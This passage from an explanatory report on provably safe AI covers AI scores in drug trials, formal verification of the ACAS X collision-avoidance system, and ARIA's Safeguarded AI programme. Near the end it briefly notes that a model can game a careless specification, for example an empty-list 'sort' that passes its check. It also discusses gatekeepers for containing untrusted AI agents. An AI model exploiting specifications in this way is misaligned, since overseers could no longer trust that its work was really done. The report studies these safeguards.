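| 400 | 0.5 | 90% | 5% |
| 300 | 0.5 | 80% | 5% |
| 300 | 0.3 | 72% | 5% |
| 300 | 0 | 68% | 5% |

Schuler and colleagues proved that, in large samples, the estimated effect is unbiased and the false positive rate is correct for practically any prognostic model, even one trained on the wrong kind of patients. They also proved that, if the drug helps everyone equally, a perfect prognostic score gives the most precise estimate any reasonable method could get from the same information.

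A drug company can therefore use an AI model that nobody understands, much as the water engineers could use any AI that proposed a safe pumping rate, because the drug must still pass a randomised comparison. A bad prediction wastes money and may lead a company to abandon a drug that would have helped patients, but it doesn't make a useless drug more likely to pass.

The savings are moderate. Schuler and colleagues, who worked at Unlearn.AI, a company that develops such models, estimated that trials could shrink by 10% to 30%. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (Yang, 2026) cites a later reanalysis of the AWARE Alzheimer's trial, in which the score reduced unexplained variance by about 9% to 15%. A trial of 400 patients would then need 340 to 364. Part of the gain may be available without AI. If a patient's first memory score alone has a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome, adjusting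 for it cuts the trial to 336 patients, and an AI score with a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by only another 36.

### Europe's qualified approval

In its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022), the European Medicines Agency's committee on human medicines accepted the method, whose trade name is PROCOVA, for the main analysis of later-stage (phase 2 and phase 3) trials where the outcome is a quantity such as a memory score. The committee agreed that control of false positives is "not dependent on the choice or performance of the prognostic model". It attached the usual technical conditions, including a large enough sample and either equal variances or equal numbers in the two groups. The model's prognostic score must also be independent of the new trial's data.

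EMA was much more careful about the number of patients. It declined to approve any general procedure for building the prediction model, because it couldn't foresee whether prediction would succeed in every disease. It warned that complex models can fit their training data too closely, so companies should measure the correlation on separate data and plan the trial using a lower value. In the example, a planner who expects a correlation of 0.5 but uses 0.4 would recruit 336 patients instead of 300. If the score then proved useless, the trial's power would be 73%.

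EMA also noted that the score can perform worse than simpler methods. Ordinary adjustment estimates the weights for age or memory from the new trial, whereas the weights inside a prognostic score stay fixed. If the trial's patients differ from those in the training data, a simple model with newly estimated weights may predict better. Few other diseases will have data as stable as those for Alzheimer's disease, which the applicant had chosen partly because standard care and the usual outcome measures had hardly changed in 17 years.

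In May 2026, two statisticians from the European regulatory network told an industry group that they saw few submissions with such combined scores, according to minutes from EFSPI (2026), the European federation of statisticians in the pharmaceutical industry. They disliked scores that nobody can interpret and worried that every company would use its own. They also reported some scepticism about whether covariates should be used to shrink trials at all, since researchers need enough patients to study safety and subgroups.

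The industry statisticians replied that a score used only for precision does not obviously need to be interpretable. The mathematics supports them on false positives. They added that companies can make trials smaller in other ways, such as admitting a narrower range of patients or changing what they measure, which may be worse for science. The regulators' point about safety is harder to answer, because the formula for the number of patients concerns only the main outcome.

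The EMA's opinion doesn't cover yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient has a heart attack. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) extends the method to these outcomes by using the predicted probability of the event as the score. Yang notes that the FDA's final 2023 guidance on covariate adjustment is consistent with this kind of analysis.

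### When a model replaces the control group

A prognostic score supplements real patients who didn't get the drug. A *virtual control* takes their place. Researchers give the drug to everyone, and a model predicts how each patient would have fared without it. The estimated effect is then:

effect = average of (actual outcome − predicted outcome)

Replacing the control group with a model's predictions could halve the number of patients, and nobody would get a placebo. But any error in the average prediction would shift the estimated treatment effect by the same amount.

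Suppose a model trained on old Alzheimer's trials predicts that untreated patients will lose 5 points on a memory scale in a year, but care has since improved and they would now lose only 4. A company gives a useless drug to 200 patients, who lose 4 points on average, so compared with the prediction the drug appears to prevent a point of decline. If individual results vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 6, the trial will show a significant benefit about 65% of the time. With 800 patients it will do so more than 99% of the time, because a larger trial measures the model's one-point error more precisely. In a randomised trial, the better care would help both groups equally, and the chance of wrongly finding a benefit would stay at 2.5%.

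Yang points out that testing the model on old data can't rule this out, because the error comes from what has changed since those data were collected. If the new trial has no control group, it can't reveal the error either, and nothing is left to serve as a runtime monitor, in the terminology of guaranteed safe AI.

A company can also keep a small randomised control group and add virtual controls to it. The real controls then provide a weak check. With 50 of them, a standard test would detect the one-point error in only about 22% of trials.

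*In silico* trials generate both the patients and their responses. Yang warns that errors in the two steps compound, and considers such trials most useful for exploring designs before anyone enrols. A company can run thousands of simulated trials to compare entry rules, visit schedules and sample sizes. If the model is wrong, the company may choose a poor design, but a real randomised trial still tests whether the drug works. Far more would depend on the simulation if a regulator treated its output as evidence about the drug.

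FDA built its approach to AI around this difference. Under its draft guidance of January 2025, the evidence a company must provide depends on how much a decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. Yang's survey of November 2026 still lists the guidance as a draft. FDA and EMA agreed on joint principles for using AI in drug development in January 2026, and a European group is working on more specific guidance for clinical development. None of these documents endorses a particular use of simulated patients.

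### Borrowing from earlier trials

Bayesian statistics offers a more established way to bring in outside information. The analysts begin with a *prior*, a probability distribution that summarises what they believed about the drug's effect before the trial. They combine it with the trial's data to get a *posterior*, which describes what they should believe afterwards. The drug succeeds if the posterior probability of a worthwhile benefit is high enough. In FDA's notation:

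Pr(d > a) > c

Here d is the size of the effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit and c is the required probability.

In 2022, the FDA approved Rebyota on this kind of evidence. Rebyota uses bacteria from donated stool to prevent repeat infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a common cause of diarrhoea after antibiotics. The main analysis of its phase 3 trial formally included data from an earlier phase 2 trial of the same product.

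Borrowing from earlier trials raises power, but the false positive rate then depends on the prior. In the 400-patient memory trial, if outcomes have a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error of the estimated effect is 0.6 points. Without borrowing, the drug needs to show a benefit of about 1.18 points. Suppose an earlier trial found a benefit of 1.5 points with a standard error of 0.9. Weighting each result by its precision gives the new trial 69% of the weight and the old one 31%. If success requires a 97.5% probability that the drug helps at all, a benefit of 0.75 points in the new trial is enough.

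Borrowing from the earlier result raises power from about 80% to 94% for a drug that really saves 1.7 points. If the drug does nothing, the earlier result was a fluke, and borrowing from it raises the chance of a false success from 2.5% to about 11%.

Bayesians can reasonably reply that the 11% applies only if the drug is useless, and the earlier trial is evidence that it isn't. A regulator may care more about the probability that the drug works, given everything known about it, than about an error rate calculated as if nothing were known. FDA accepts this reasoning in some cases. Its draft guidance allows a company and the agency to agree not to hold a Bayesian trial to the conventional error rate, but says the accuracy of the conclusions then depends strongly on the prior. The company must justify the prior in advance and simulate what happens if it conflicts with the new data, including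 the case where the drug has no effect. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) likewise stresses that the message for companies goes beyond FDA allowing Bayesian methods.

The case for borrowing data is strongest when patients are scarce. For a rare disease, a guarantee that holds under any biological assumptions may require more patients than exist, just as a sound model of a tank can be too imprecise to show that any command is safe. A narrow biological assumption can then be worth making. Supporting analyses of pediatric trials for two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, borrowed results from adults. FDA reviewers judged the adult data relevant because type 2 diabetes, though it progresses differently in children, has a similar underlying mechanism. Specialists can examine this claim, which concerns one mechanism in one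 disease.

FDA published the Bayesian guidance as a draft in January 2026, and its recommendations are not binding. The European regulators who met EFSPI said they were neither for nor against Bayesian methods, but that such submissions are currently hard to get through the process. They remained concerned about false positives in the trials meant to confirm that a drug works.

### Proofs about the protocol

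ARIA's project in this field dealt with trial planning. Lindus Health (2025), which runs trials for drug developers, announced in April 2025 that it would work with Nobuko Yoshida's research group at the University of Oxford. They planned an AI system that would recommend good practice to trial designers and use mathematical proof to give "verifiable safety guarantees". Lindus Health expected shorter set-up times and lower costs.

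The announcement didn't specify which properties the system would prove, and neither partner appears to have published results. The nearest public description of the Oxford group's approach concerns a sister project on business processes. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI for business* says that Yoshida and David Parker planned to describe such processes with probabilistic models and check them with PRISM. The same tools could plausibly check a trial's schedule of visits, doses and approvals, but this guarantee would differ from the one randomisation provides. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* still names clinical trial design as a target, alongside grids and supply chains.

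A project outside the programme comes closer to producing a certificate for a trial. *StatClaim* (Manathunga, 2026) presents a language in which researchers write a study's design and analysis plan as a program. Each part of the plan has a type that records its statistical role, and the software rejects combinations that don't fit together. It can also prove some statistical claims in the proof checker Lean, and it produces certificates that others can replay. Its reports separate what Lean has proved from what holds only under stated assumptions, what rests on a cited paper and what the researchers have simply declared.

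Those labels matter because much of the support for a real plan's claims may not be proof. Manathunga's case study encodes only part of a published trial's analysis plan, and it relies on cited methods and conditional proofs. A gatekeeper of this kind could still be useful. EFSPI's minutes record regulators complaining about basic errors in submissions, such as treating a statistically non-significant result as proof that a drug has no effect. An AI system could draft a plan, and the software could reject it if the plan's claims didn't follow from its design.

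Errors can arise when a trial protocol's ordinary language is translated into a program. Suppose a protocol excludes anyone who has had chemotherapy "in the last four weeks". One AI system may count back from the day the patient signs up and another from the first dose. Each can write a program that provably satisfies its own reading, but the two programs will admit different patients. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) compares how two AI agents formalise real eligibility rules in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It warns that a program can pass verification without being faithful to the text, and so could misjudge a patient's eligibility.

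### What a 5% error rate leaves open

Even when trials have a low false positive rate, the share of useless drugs among those that pass depends on which drugs companies choose to test. Suppose companies run 1,000 trials with 80% power, and 100 of the drugs work. The trials will pass 80 of those and about 22 of the 900 useless drugs, so roughly a fifth of the drugs that pass are useless. If half the drugs worked, the share would be only 3%. Better biology would lower the share by helping companies choose drugs that work, although the trial's limit on false positives holds without it. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* similarly distinguishes a trial's chance of success, which depends on the quality of the drug, from the speed at which people can run it.

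The researchers also choose the *endpoint*, the outcome that decides the trial. A trial can correctly show that a drug lowers a substance in the blood even if patients feel no better and live no longer. Random assignment can't determine whether the endpoint matters to patients, and someone has to judge that when writing the specification.

A smaller trial is also more likely to miss side effects. If a drug seriously harms one patient in a hundred, a trial that gives it to 200 people has a 13% chance of seeing no case. If an AI score cuts the trial from 400 to 300 patients, only 150 receive the drug, and that chance rises to 22%. A good score makes up for the missing patients in measuring the main outcome, but it can't reveal a harm that none of the remaining patients suffered.

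A smaller trial helps most with recruitment. In a presentation to the Society for Clinical Trials, Hoseyni (2026) reported that 53% of trials worldwide failed to enrol patients on time in 2012 and 37% in 2023. Needing 60 fewer patients would shorten some of those delays, but it wouldn't make the remaining patients easier to find.

The guarantee can also fail after random assignment if patients leave. Suppose a useless memory drug has unpleasant side effects, and the 10% of the drug group whose memory would have declined the most drop out. If the analysts ignore them, the rest of the group looks about 1.2 points better than the control group, and with 200 patients assigned to each group, the analysts will find a false benefit more than half the time. They can avoid this by counting every patient in the group the computer assigned them to, but they need to know what happened to the patients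 who left. The trial team can usually find out by following up with them, which takes staff and money.

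## Aircraft collision avoidance

Aircraft collision avoidance is better suited to safety proofs than treating a patient with a new drug. Aircraft motion follows simple equations, instruments track it continuously, and the main safety requirement is that the aircraft don't collide. Regulators have also approved a collision avoidance system that chooses its actions from a computer-optimised table. This system is one of the closest precedents for letting AI act within a well-modelled domain.

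Since the 1990s, large airliners have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control in roughly the last minute before a possible collision. It first issues a *traffic alert* to help the pilots find the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues an *advisory*, such as an instruction to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) report in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the rate of mid-air collisions involving jet airliners has fallen by a factor of nearly 100 since 1970, to about one in 650 million flight hours. They credit TCAS with an important part of this decline.

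TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. It extends both flight paths in straight lines, assumes that the pilot will react after five seconds, and chooses the mildest advisory that keeps the aircraft far enough apart. The rules produce many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace, and the effects of changing one can be hard to predict. In the early 2010s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to support a replacement, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). Its versions include Xa for airliners, Xu for drones and Xr for helicopters.

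### Working backwards from a collision

ACAS X looks up its decisions in a table of costs. To build the table, engineers describe an encounter as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, possible actions, probabilities for what happens next, and costs. For an airliner, the state consists of the height difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory and the time until the two are too close horizontally. The model treats the other aircraft's acceleration and the pilot's delay in obeying as random. A collision has a very high cost, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a low cost to discourage false alarms.

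A method called *dynamic programming* then finds the action with the lowest expected penalty in each state, working backwards from the moment the aircraft pass. In a toy version with invented numbers, the aircraft collide if their height difference is zero when they pass. The penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 10 points for each step an advisory lasts. Without an advisory, the height difference stays the same half the time and otherwise changes by 100 feet, up or down with equal probability. An advisory moves the aircraft 100 feet further apart 90% of the time. Otherwise, the pilot reacts too late and the height difference stays the same.

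| Height difference | One step before passing: no advisory / advisory | Two steps before passing: no advisory / advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 feet | 500 / 110 | 60 / 30 |
| 100 feet | 250 / 10 | 32.5 / 11 |
| 200 feet | 0 / 10 | 2.5 / 10 |

Two steps before the aircraft pass each other, when they are 200 feet apart, there is a one-in-four chance that the gap will shrink to 100 feet, where the best action has a penalty of 10. Waiting therefore has an average penalty of 2.5, compared with 10 for an immediate advisory, so the system does not issue an advisory yet.

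The sensors aren't exact, so in flight ACAS X averages the costs over all the states the aircraft might be in and picks the action with the lowest average. It also adds some costs that are hard to build into the table, such as one to prevent an instruction to descend when the aircraft is close to the ground.

Katz and colleagues, who include developers of ACAS X, describe 15 months of tuning in which engineers alternated between simulating encounters and adjusting the system. The FAA's simulation-based safety studies found that the airliner version improved safety by 20% over TCAS and issued 65% fewer alerts, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

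### Checking 649 billion cases

The FAA also funded an attempt to prove ACAS X safe. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) defines a near miss as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. No system can prevent every near miss, because the aircraft may already be too close to avoid one. The researchers therefore worked out a *safe region* for each advisory, the set of positions and speeds from which obeying it is certain to prevent a near miss. They proved these regions correct in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions.

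The proof assumes that the pilot starts to obey an advisory within five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of g (the acceleration of gravity) or more. For a strengthened advisory, it assumes three seconds and a third of g. It also assumes that sensors are perfect, that neither aircraft turns, and that the other aircraft, the *intruder*, keeps a constant speed and direction.

Suppose two airliners are flying level towards each other at the same height, and one receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If its pilot stays level for five seconds and then pulls up at a quarter of g, the aircraft will be 100 feet higher about 10.6 seconds after the advisory. But the proof can't assume level flight during the delay. It has to allow for the aircraft accelerating downwards at up to a third of g until the pilot obeys. The aircraft must then stop descending and climb back past the other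 one's height, so guaranteeing that it ends up 100 feet above takes almost 30 seconds. Because of this conservatism, a gatekeeper that required the guarantee would need the advisory nearly three times as early, when many encounters would still resolve without one.

Once the safe regions were proved, checking a table entry took only simple arithmetic. Jeannin and colleagues compared the table's choice with these regions at 648,591,384,375 points. With a three-second delay, they found about 15 billion points (2.3%) where the table's choice was not provably safe but another advisory would have been. The other 97.7% includes both points where the table's choice was provably safe and points where no advisory was.

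In one counterexample, an airliner is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. Without an advisory, they would pass more than 1,000 feet apart. The table issues a "do not climb" advisory, the pilot levels off, and about 20 seconds later the aircraft are within 67 feet of each other vertically. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the two would meet horizontally, and the developers began to correct it.

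The 2.3% is not the chance of a bad advisory in flight, because the points are packed more densely where encounters are dangerous and the proof assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory for ever, whereas ACAS X can issue a better one a second later. The comparison could also miss real faults, because the system blends neighbouring entries between the points and can issue an advisory that is not the best choice at any of them. The researchers also left out the penalties that ACAS X adds in flight, including those for being close to the ground.

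In the notation for sound models, M(x) covers every vertical manoeuvre the pilot might make before obeying an advisory, but leaves out turns by either aircraft. Later proofs removed some of these restrictions. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* accounts for follow-up advisories, and *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions. Jeannin and colleagues also suggested checking each advisory against the safe regions during flight and replacing any that failed, which is almost exactly what a gatekeeper does. In 2015 this was one of three options they were discussing with the developers.

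### Forty-five small neural networks

A large table takes up onboard memory, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to imitate the drone version of the table. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five measurements, such as the distance and direction of the intruding aircraft, and outputs either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

These networks became the first standard test for neural network verifiers. In 2017 they were the main demonstration for Reluplex, an early solver that, like the power grid verifiers, splits neurons into cases. The engineers behind the collision avoidance software wrote the properties to check, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks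 Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses the same networks and allows verifiers 116 seconds for each of 186 checks.

Most of these checks concern a single output. Katz and colleagues give the example of proving that a network always advises a climb when both aircraft are level and the intruder is below, but this doesn't show that the aircraft will climb in time. *Closed-loop verification* also covers the flight, in which the network gives an advisory, the aircraft move, and the network receives new measurements, repeating until the aircraft have passed each other. Any uncertainty about the aircraft's positions after one step carries over into the next, so bounds tight enough for one decision may be too loose for a whole encounter.

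Recent work still tends to address one half of this problem. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates bounds on how often the networks break a property when their inputs vary at random, but doesn't model the flight. Even on this narrower problem, one of the older tools in its comparison ran out of time on every collision avoidance case. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) models the aircraft's motion, but its theorem involves no neural network and assumes that every advisory comes from a safe region. Joining the two would require a proof that the networks never leave the safe regions. It would also require new regions, because those of Jeannin and colleagues cover climbs and descents, while these networks order turns.

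Another approach is to assume that the network may be wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes safety nets as a way to certify neural networks by design, an idea similar to the backup controller in guaranteed safe AI.

### When the pilot does something else

In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advisory. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. A crew that does the opposite of its advisory therefore moves in the same direction as the other aircraft, and the coordination increases the danger. Katz and colleagues consider TCAS's fixed assumptions about what pilots will do a factor in the accident.

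Procedures now require pilots to follow an advisory over a controller's instructions, and controllers to stop directing an aircraft once its pilot reports an advisory. In effect, these rules bring people's behavior closer to the model, which a retailer can't do with its customers.

Even with training, nearly half of pilots in a study cited by Morast (2026), in *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed*, responded to advisories weakly or incorrectly. Morast has a reason to stress this weakness, because the article promotes cockpit traffic displays as an addition to TCAS. But the article also describes how TCAS prevented a collision between two passenger aircraft over Atlanta in the summer of 2026, with seconds to spare. Katz and colleagues quote an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews respond.

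The system can also stop working without the pilots noticing. In 2006 an Embraer jet and a Boeing 737 collided head-on over Brazil. The Embraer's pilots hadn't realised that their transponder was not operating. This radio reports an aircraft's height and identity, and without it neither crew received a warning. The FAA has since tightened its safety criteria. Maggard (2023) notes in *Collision Avoidance Systems* that the old equipment standard did not mention the effect of failing to issue an advisory against a real threat. The ACAS Xa standard classes this failure as hazardous.

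### An alert with no instruction

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet's crew received a traffic alert about 20 seconds beforehand but no advisory, because TCAS issues none to a descending aircraft below 900 feet. Pilots are instructed not to manoeuvre on a traffic alert alone. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation for the NTSB, Wagner (2026) concluded that the system had worked as designed.

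The designers chose the cut-off to prevent false alarms. In early versions of TCAS, aircraft waiting on the ground triggered advisories in others coming in to land. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but the NTSB found that nobody had lowered the cut-off to take advantage of this.

ACAS Xa has the same cut-off. In the NTSB's simulations of the accident, it gave its traffic alert eight seconds earlier than TCAS, and lowering the cut-off to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near miss by more than 90%. Fitting the helicopter with an early version of ACAS Xr reduced the risk by more than half, even with the jet's equipment unchanged. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) also traces the accident to wider failures by the FAA and the army in airspace design, oversight and risk management.

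A perfect proof about the table would not have helped the jet's passengers. The safe regions describe what happens if the system issues an advisory and the pilot obeys it, but the system issued no advisories below 900 feet. The physics and the software were both correct. The gap came from an old compromise about false alarms that was part of the specification.

### Thirteen years without a passenger

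In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues expected ACAS X to enter service around 2020.

| Date | Progress of the airliner version, ACAS Xa |
|---|---|
| Early 2010s | The FAA begins to support development |
| 2013 | Work starts on the technical standard |
| 2018 | The standard is complete |
| February 2020 | The FAA's equipment approval standard takes effect |
| September 2023 | No manufacturer has applied for certification |
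| March 2025 | Europe accepts the system |
| January 2026 | No operational system is in use |

The European Union (2025) accepted ACAS Xa as an alternative to the latest version of TCAS. FlightGlobal describes this as the first major change to the EU's collision avoidance rules since 2015. Before the EU accepted ACAS Xa, Boeing and Airbus would not install it because they couldn't certify it for European airspace. The International Federation of Airworthiness writes that ACAS X is already replacing TCAS on airliners, but the NTSB's investigators found none deployed, and their account is more detailed.

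Airlines still have little reason to switch. The FAA stopped accepting applications for new TCAS designs in 2022, but manufacturers can keep producing existing ones indefinitely, and no rule requires a change.

Progress on collision avoidance has been slow for a strategy that needs many new domains, even though the field started with decades of experience, good radar data and a specification that fits in one sentence. Teams could work on different domains in parallel, but each domain would need its own experts, tests and regulators, and few would start with these advantages.

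Advocates can reply that AI now speeds up modelling and proof. It could plausibly have shortened the 15 months of tuning and helped sort the billions of counterexamples. Some of the work is also reusable. The safe regions are formulas that don't depend on any particular table, so engineers only have to repeat the comparison after an update. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* shows that a safety proof for one version of the formulas can carry over to an equivalent version with little extra effort.

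Most of the delay, however, came after the work on the standard. If AI had cut that work from five years to one and the later steps had taken as long as they did, Europe would still have accepted the system about eight years after the work began. Flight tests also take time. The developers flew 279 scripted encounters, and airline pilots then used the system for nine months across the United States. Both stages led to changes, including to the traffic alerts.

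Adoption may be unusually slow in aviation. Aircraft have to coordinate with one another, so regulators and manufacturers around the world must agree, and TCAS already worked well enough that there was no urgency to replace it. A company needs much less permission to install a gatekeeper in its own warehouse. A power grid is closer to aviation, because a controller's mistakes can affect millions of people who never agreed to its use.

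## ARIA's programme and its move from infrastructure to software

The pilots on home energy devices, medicine supply chains and trial planning were part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that ARIA has run since mid-2024 and plans to finish at the end of 2027. Dalrymple designed it to test guaranteed safe AI in a few well-modelled domains. Within two years, ARIA had cancelled much of his plan and moved the programme's demonstrations from infrastructure to cybersecurity.

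### The plan of 2024

Dalrymple built the plan around three doubts that he wanted to overcome, with a branch of the programme for each.

| Branch | Doubt | Planned demonstration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Nobody can formally specify what it means to be safe in the real world | Experts who aren't mathematicians write models and specifications of their own systems | Continues with a wider scope and more money |
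| Machine learning | AI that provably meets a specification can't compete economically | A trained controller, in simulation, with proven safety bounds and better performance than uncertified ones | ARIA cancelled it by November 2025 |
| Applications | Nobody would use such AI, because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead | An organisation relies on such a system in practice | ARIA dropped the second phase in early 2026 and turned to cybersecurity |

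Dalrymple wanted a proof of concept by the end of the programme in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. The system had to improve on existing operations in both performance and robustness.

ARIA set aside £18 million, almost a third of the budget, for machine learning, as a single grant to a non-profit. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, due by 1 October 2025. Nine other teams worked on applications, and Oxford led two of them, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

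ARIA never awarded the £18 million and put the money into tooling instead. In ARIA's 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple recalled telling colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. The chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive agreed.

A few months later, ARIA cancelled the second round of funding for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical or operational processes. The nine first-phase projects could run to their scheduled end, and ARIA considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress. Ammann took over as programme director and Dalrymple became an adviser.

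The first phase produced groundwork, such as SAGEflex's method for training home energy controllers and the supply chain models from SAILS, which ARIA features on its programme page. Neither project published a certificate for a real system.

In the programme's second thesis, from May 2026, Ammann puts cybersecurity first, with energy, transport and supply chains to follow as the tools mature. She leaves open whether ARIA will invite another round of applications in 2027.

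### Why ARIA changed course

The cancelled grant would have paid a team to develop the AI skills that a gatekeeper needs, such as building world models and training controllers that are easy to verify. In the interview, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past twelve months had been more capable than he had expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had also exceeded expectations. This trend across four or five models led him to expect that many of the skills would soon appear in ordinary commercial models, which made a specialised team much less valuable.

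With faster progress, AI may change society sooner, so the programme also has to be useful sooner. Dalrymple argued that feedback comes much faster in information technology. Engineers can attack a copy of a program thousands of times in an afternoon, but they can't cause a national blackout to test a model of the grid. The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xa still had no operational users thirteen years after work on its technical standard began.

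He also saw a benefit for AI training. Companies need hard new tasks to train their models on, and a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of tests because a proof has to cover every case. Examples such as a verified firewall could help the next models get better at proving, which would make ARIA's tools more useful. But a model can still exploit a careless specification. If the specification for a sorting program only requires the output to be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

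The programme also changed direction for a political reason. The original plan was to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers, a hope that Dalrymple supported with a simple game-theoretic model. By May 2026, Ammann considered timely international consensus less likely, so she turned the programme towards making society harder to attack, which doesn't require rival countries or companies to agree.

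The last reason ARIA gave for dropping the second phase is the most damaging to the original idea. ARIA wrote that AI had advanced faster than it projected, which had falsified one of its hypotheses, that developers might keep AI with both beneficial and highly dangerous uses from the public. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a way of using AI that carried much less risk than a general-purpose chat service. This would matter most if developers held back models that could do serious harm, because a gatekeeper might then be one of the few ways to get useful work out of them. If anyone can already use such a model through a chat window, a gatekeeper becomes a safer product that customers may or may not prefer.

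The purpose of the proofs has changed as a result. In the 2024 plan, an AI system would help to run a grid, and a proof would limit what it could do there. In the new plan, AI agents write software and proofs about it, and people then use the software. The agents are still untrusted, and their work must still pass a checker. But the proofs are now meant more to strengthen the systems that a rogue AI or a human attacker might target than to contain the AI.

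Dalrymple's favourite idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems once used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet. Proving that the firewall blocks unauthorised commands to a power station would not require a model of the power station.

### An experiment that ARIA didn't run

ARIA's published reasons for moving to software include no findings about grids or logistics. It didn't fund the certified controller that would have shown whether proofs can compete economically, and no operator got far enough to show whether anyone would rely on one. ARIA hasn't said that disappointing pilots played a part, though a critic might suspect it, and the pilots were too preliminary to settle the question.

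The move from infrastructure to software is better evidence about timing. ARIA exists to fund research that may take three to ten years to produce results, and it says it still believes in the programme's vision, but it concluded that starting with infrastructure would be too slow. Work on grid models might help to determine how people use powerful AI if such AI were still a decade away. But if people can already buy access to it, that work will probably come too late to set the terms on which companies deploy it, though it may still improve the grid.

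Ammann's thesis acknowledges that directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable. She considers *neural certificates* a promising alternative. These are compact mathematical objects that an AI system learns by training and that a checker can verify with much less computation than it takes to find them.

The classic kind of certificate is a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns each state of the system a number, rather like the energy of a swinging pendulum. Suppose V measures the size of the swings on a grid. (The numbers here are invented.) If V shrinks by at least 10% each second from every state that the model allows, then after a minute it is at most:

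0.9⁶⁰ × V ≈ 0.002 × V

The checker only has to verify what happens in one second from each state, rather than follow every possible minute. Finding a suitable function V is the hard part, and AI can help with that. But engineers could have found such a function for the standard model of the western American grid in August 1996, even though the swings on the real grid were growing.

Most of the programme's tooling is meant to work for any domain, so it remains useful after the move to software. ARIA funds 22 theory projects, many of them on mathematical languages that could describe a program, a chemical plant and a random process in the same terms. Other teams work on a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof, and on ways for people to audit what AI agents write. Ammann compares the most ambitious version of this work to the relational model of 1970, which led to SQL, today's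 standard database language. If it succeeds, adding a grid model later could take less effort than it would have in 2024.

### Eight projects in cybersecurity

ARIA invited its first cybersecurity proposals between 18 May and 1 July 2026. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, each "blue team", which builds and verifies software, could receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million, and a "red team", which attacks the software, could receive £2 million to £3 million. The nine earlier pilots shared £5.4 million, an average of £600,000 each.

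By October, ARIA was funding eight projects to test whether AI can make formally verified defences practical at a previously unachievable scale. It has described their targets in general terms, with examples ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Containing an agent is close to the programme's original purpose, but the proof can be much narrower. It could show that an agent never opens a file or network connection without permission, and wouldn't need a model of what the agent might do with them.

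ARIA has been taking applications for a further £20 million call since September. Its blue teams must build components good enough for real use, with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties and a clear statement of what the proofs assume. According to ARIA, the teams work in eight-week cycles, and a central red team attacks each verified system.

In 2024, Dalrymple listed red-teaming among the methods that give little assurance about AI models, because even skilled attackers can't try everything. Attackers have less to test in verified software, because the proof already covers every case inside its formal model. They can concentrate on what that model leaves out.

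### A domain that people designed

People decide how a program behaves, so they don't have to discover its rules as physicists did with electricity. The designers of a programming language define what each statement does, and the maker of a processor publishes what each instruction does. If the processor works as documented, an instruction takes a given state to exactly one next state. In the notation for sound models, F(x) and M(x) are then the same single state, so the proof doesn't have to cover next states that can't occur.

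The gatekeeper for the water tank can illustrate this. Suppose it runs on a cheap controller that stores each height as a whole number of 5-centimetre units in one byte, which can hold 0 to 255. The lower limit of 2 metres is 40 units and the upper limit of 9 metres is 180. The town draws 2 to 10 units in a step, and the pump can add up to 12. The program allows a command if:

level + pump − 10 ≥ 40 and level + pump − 2 ≤ 180

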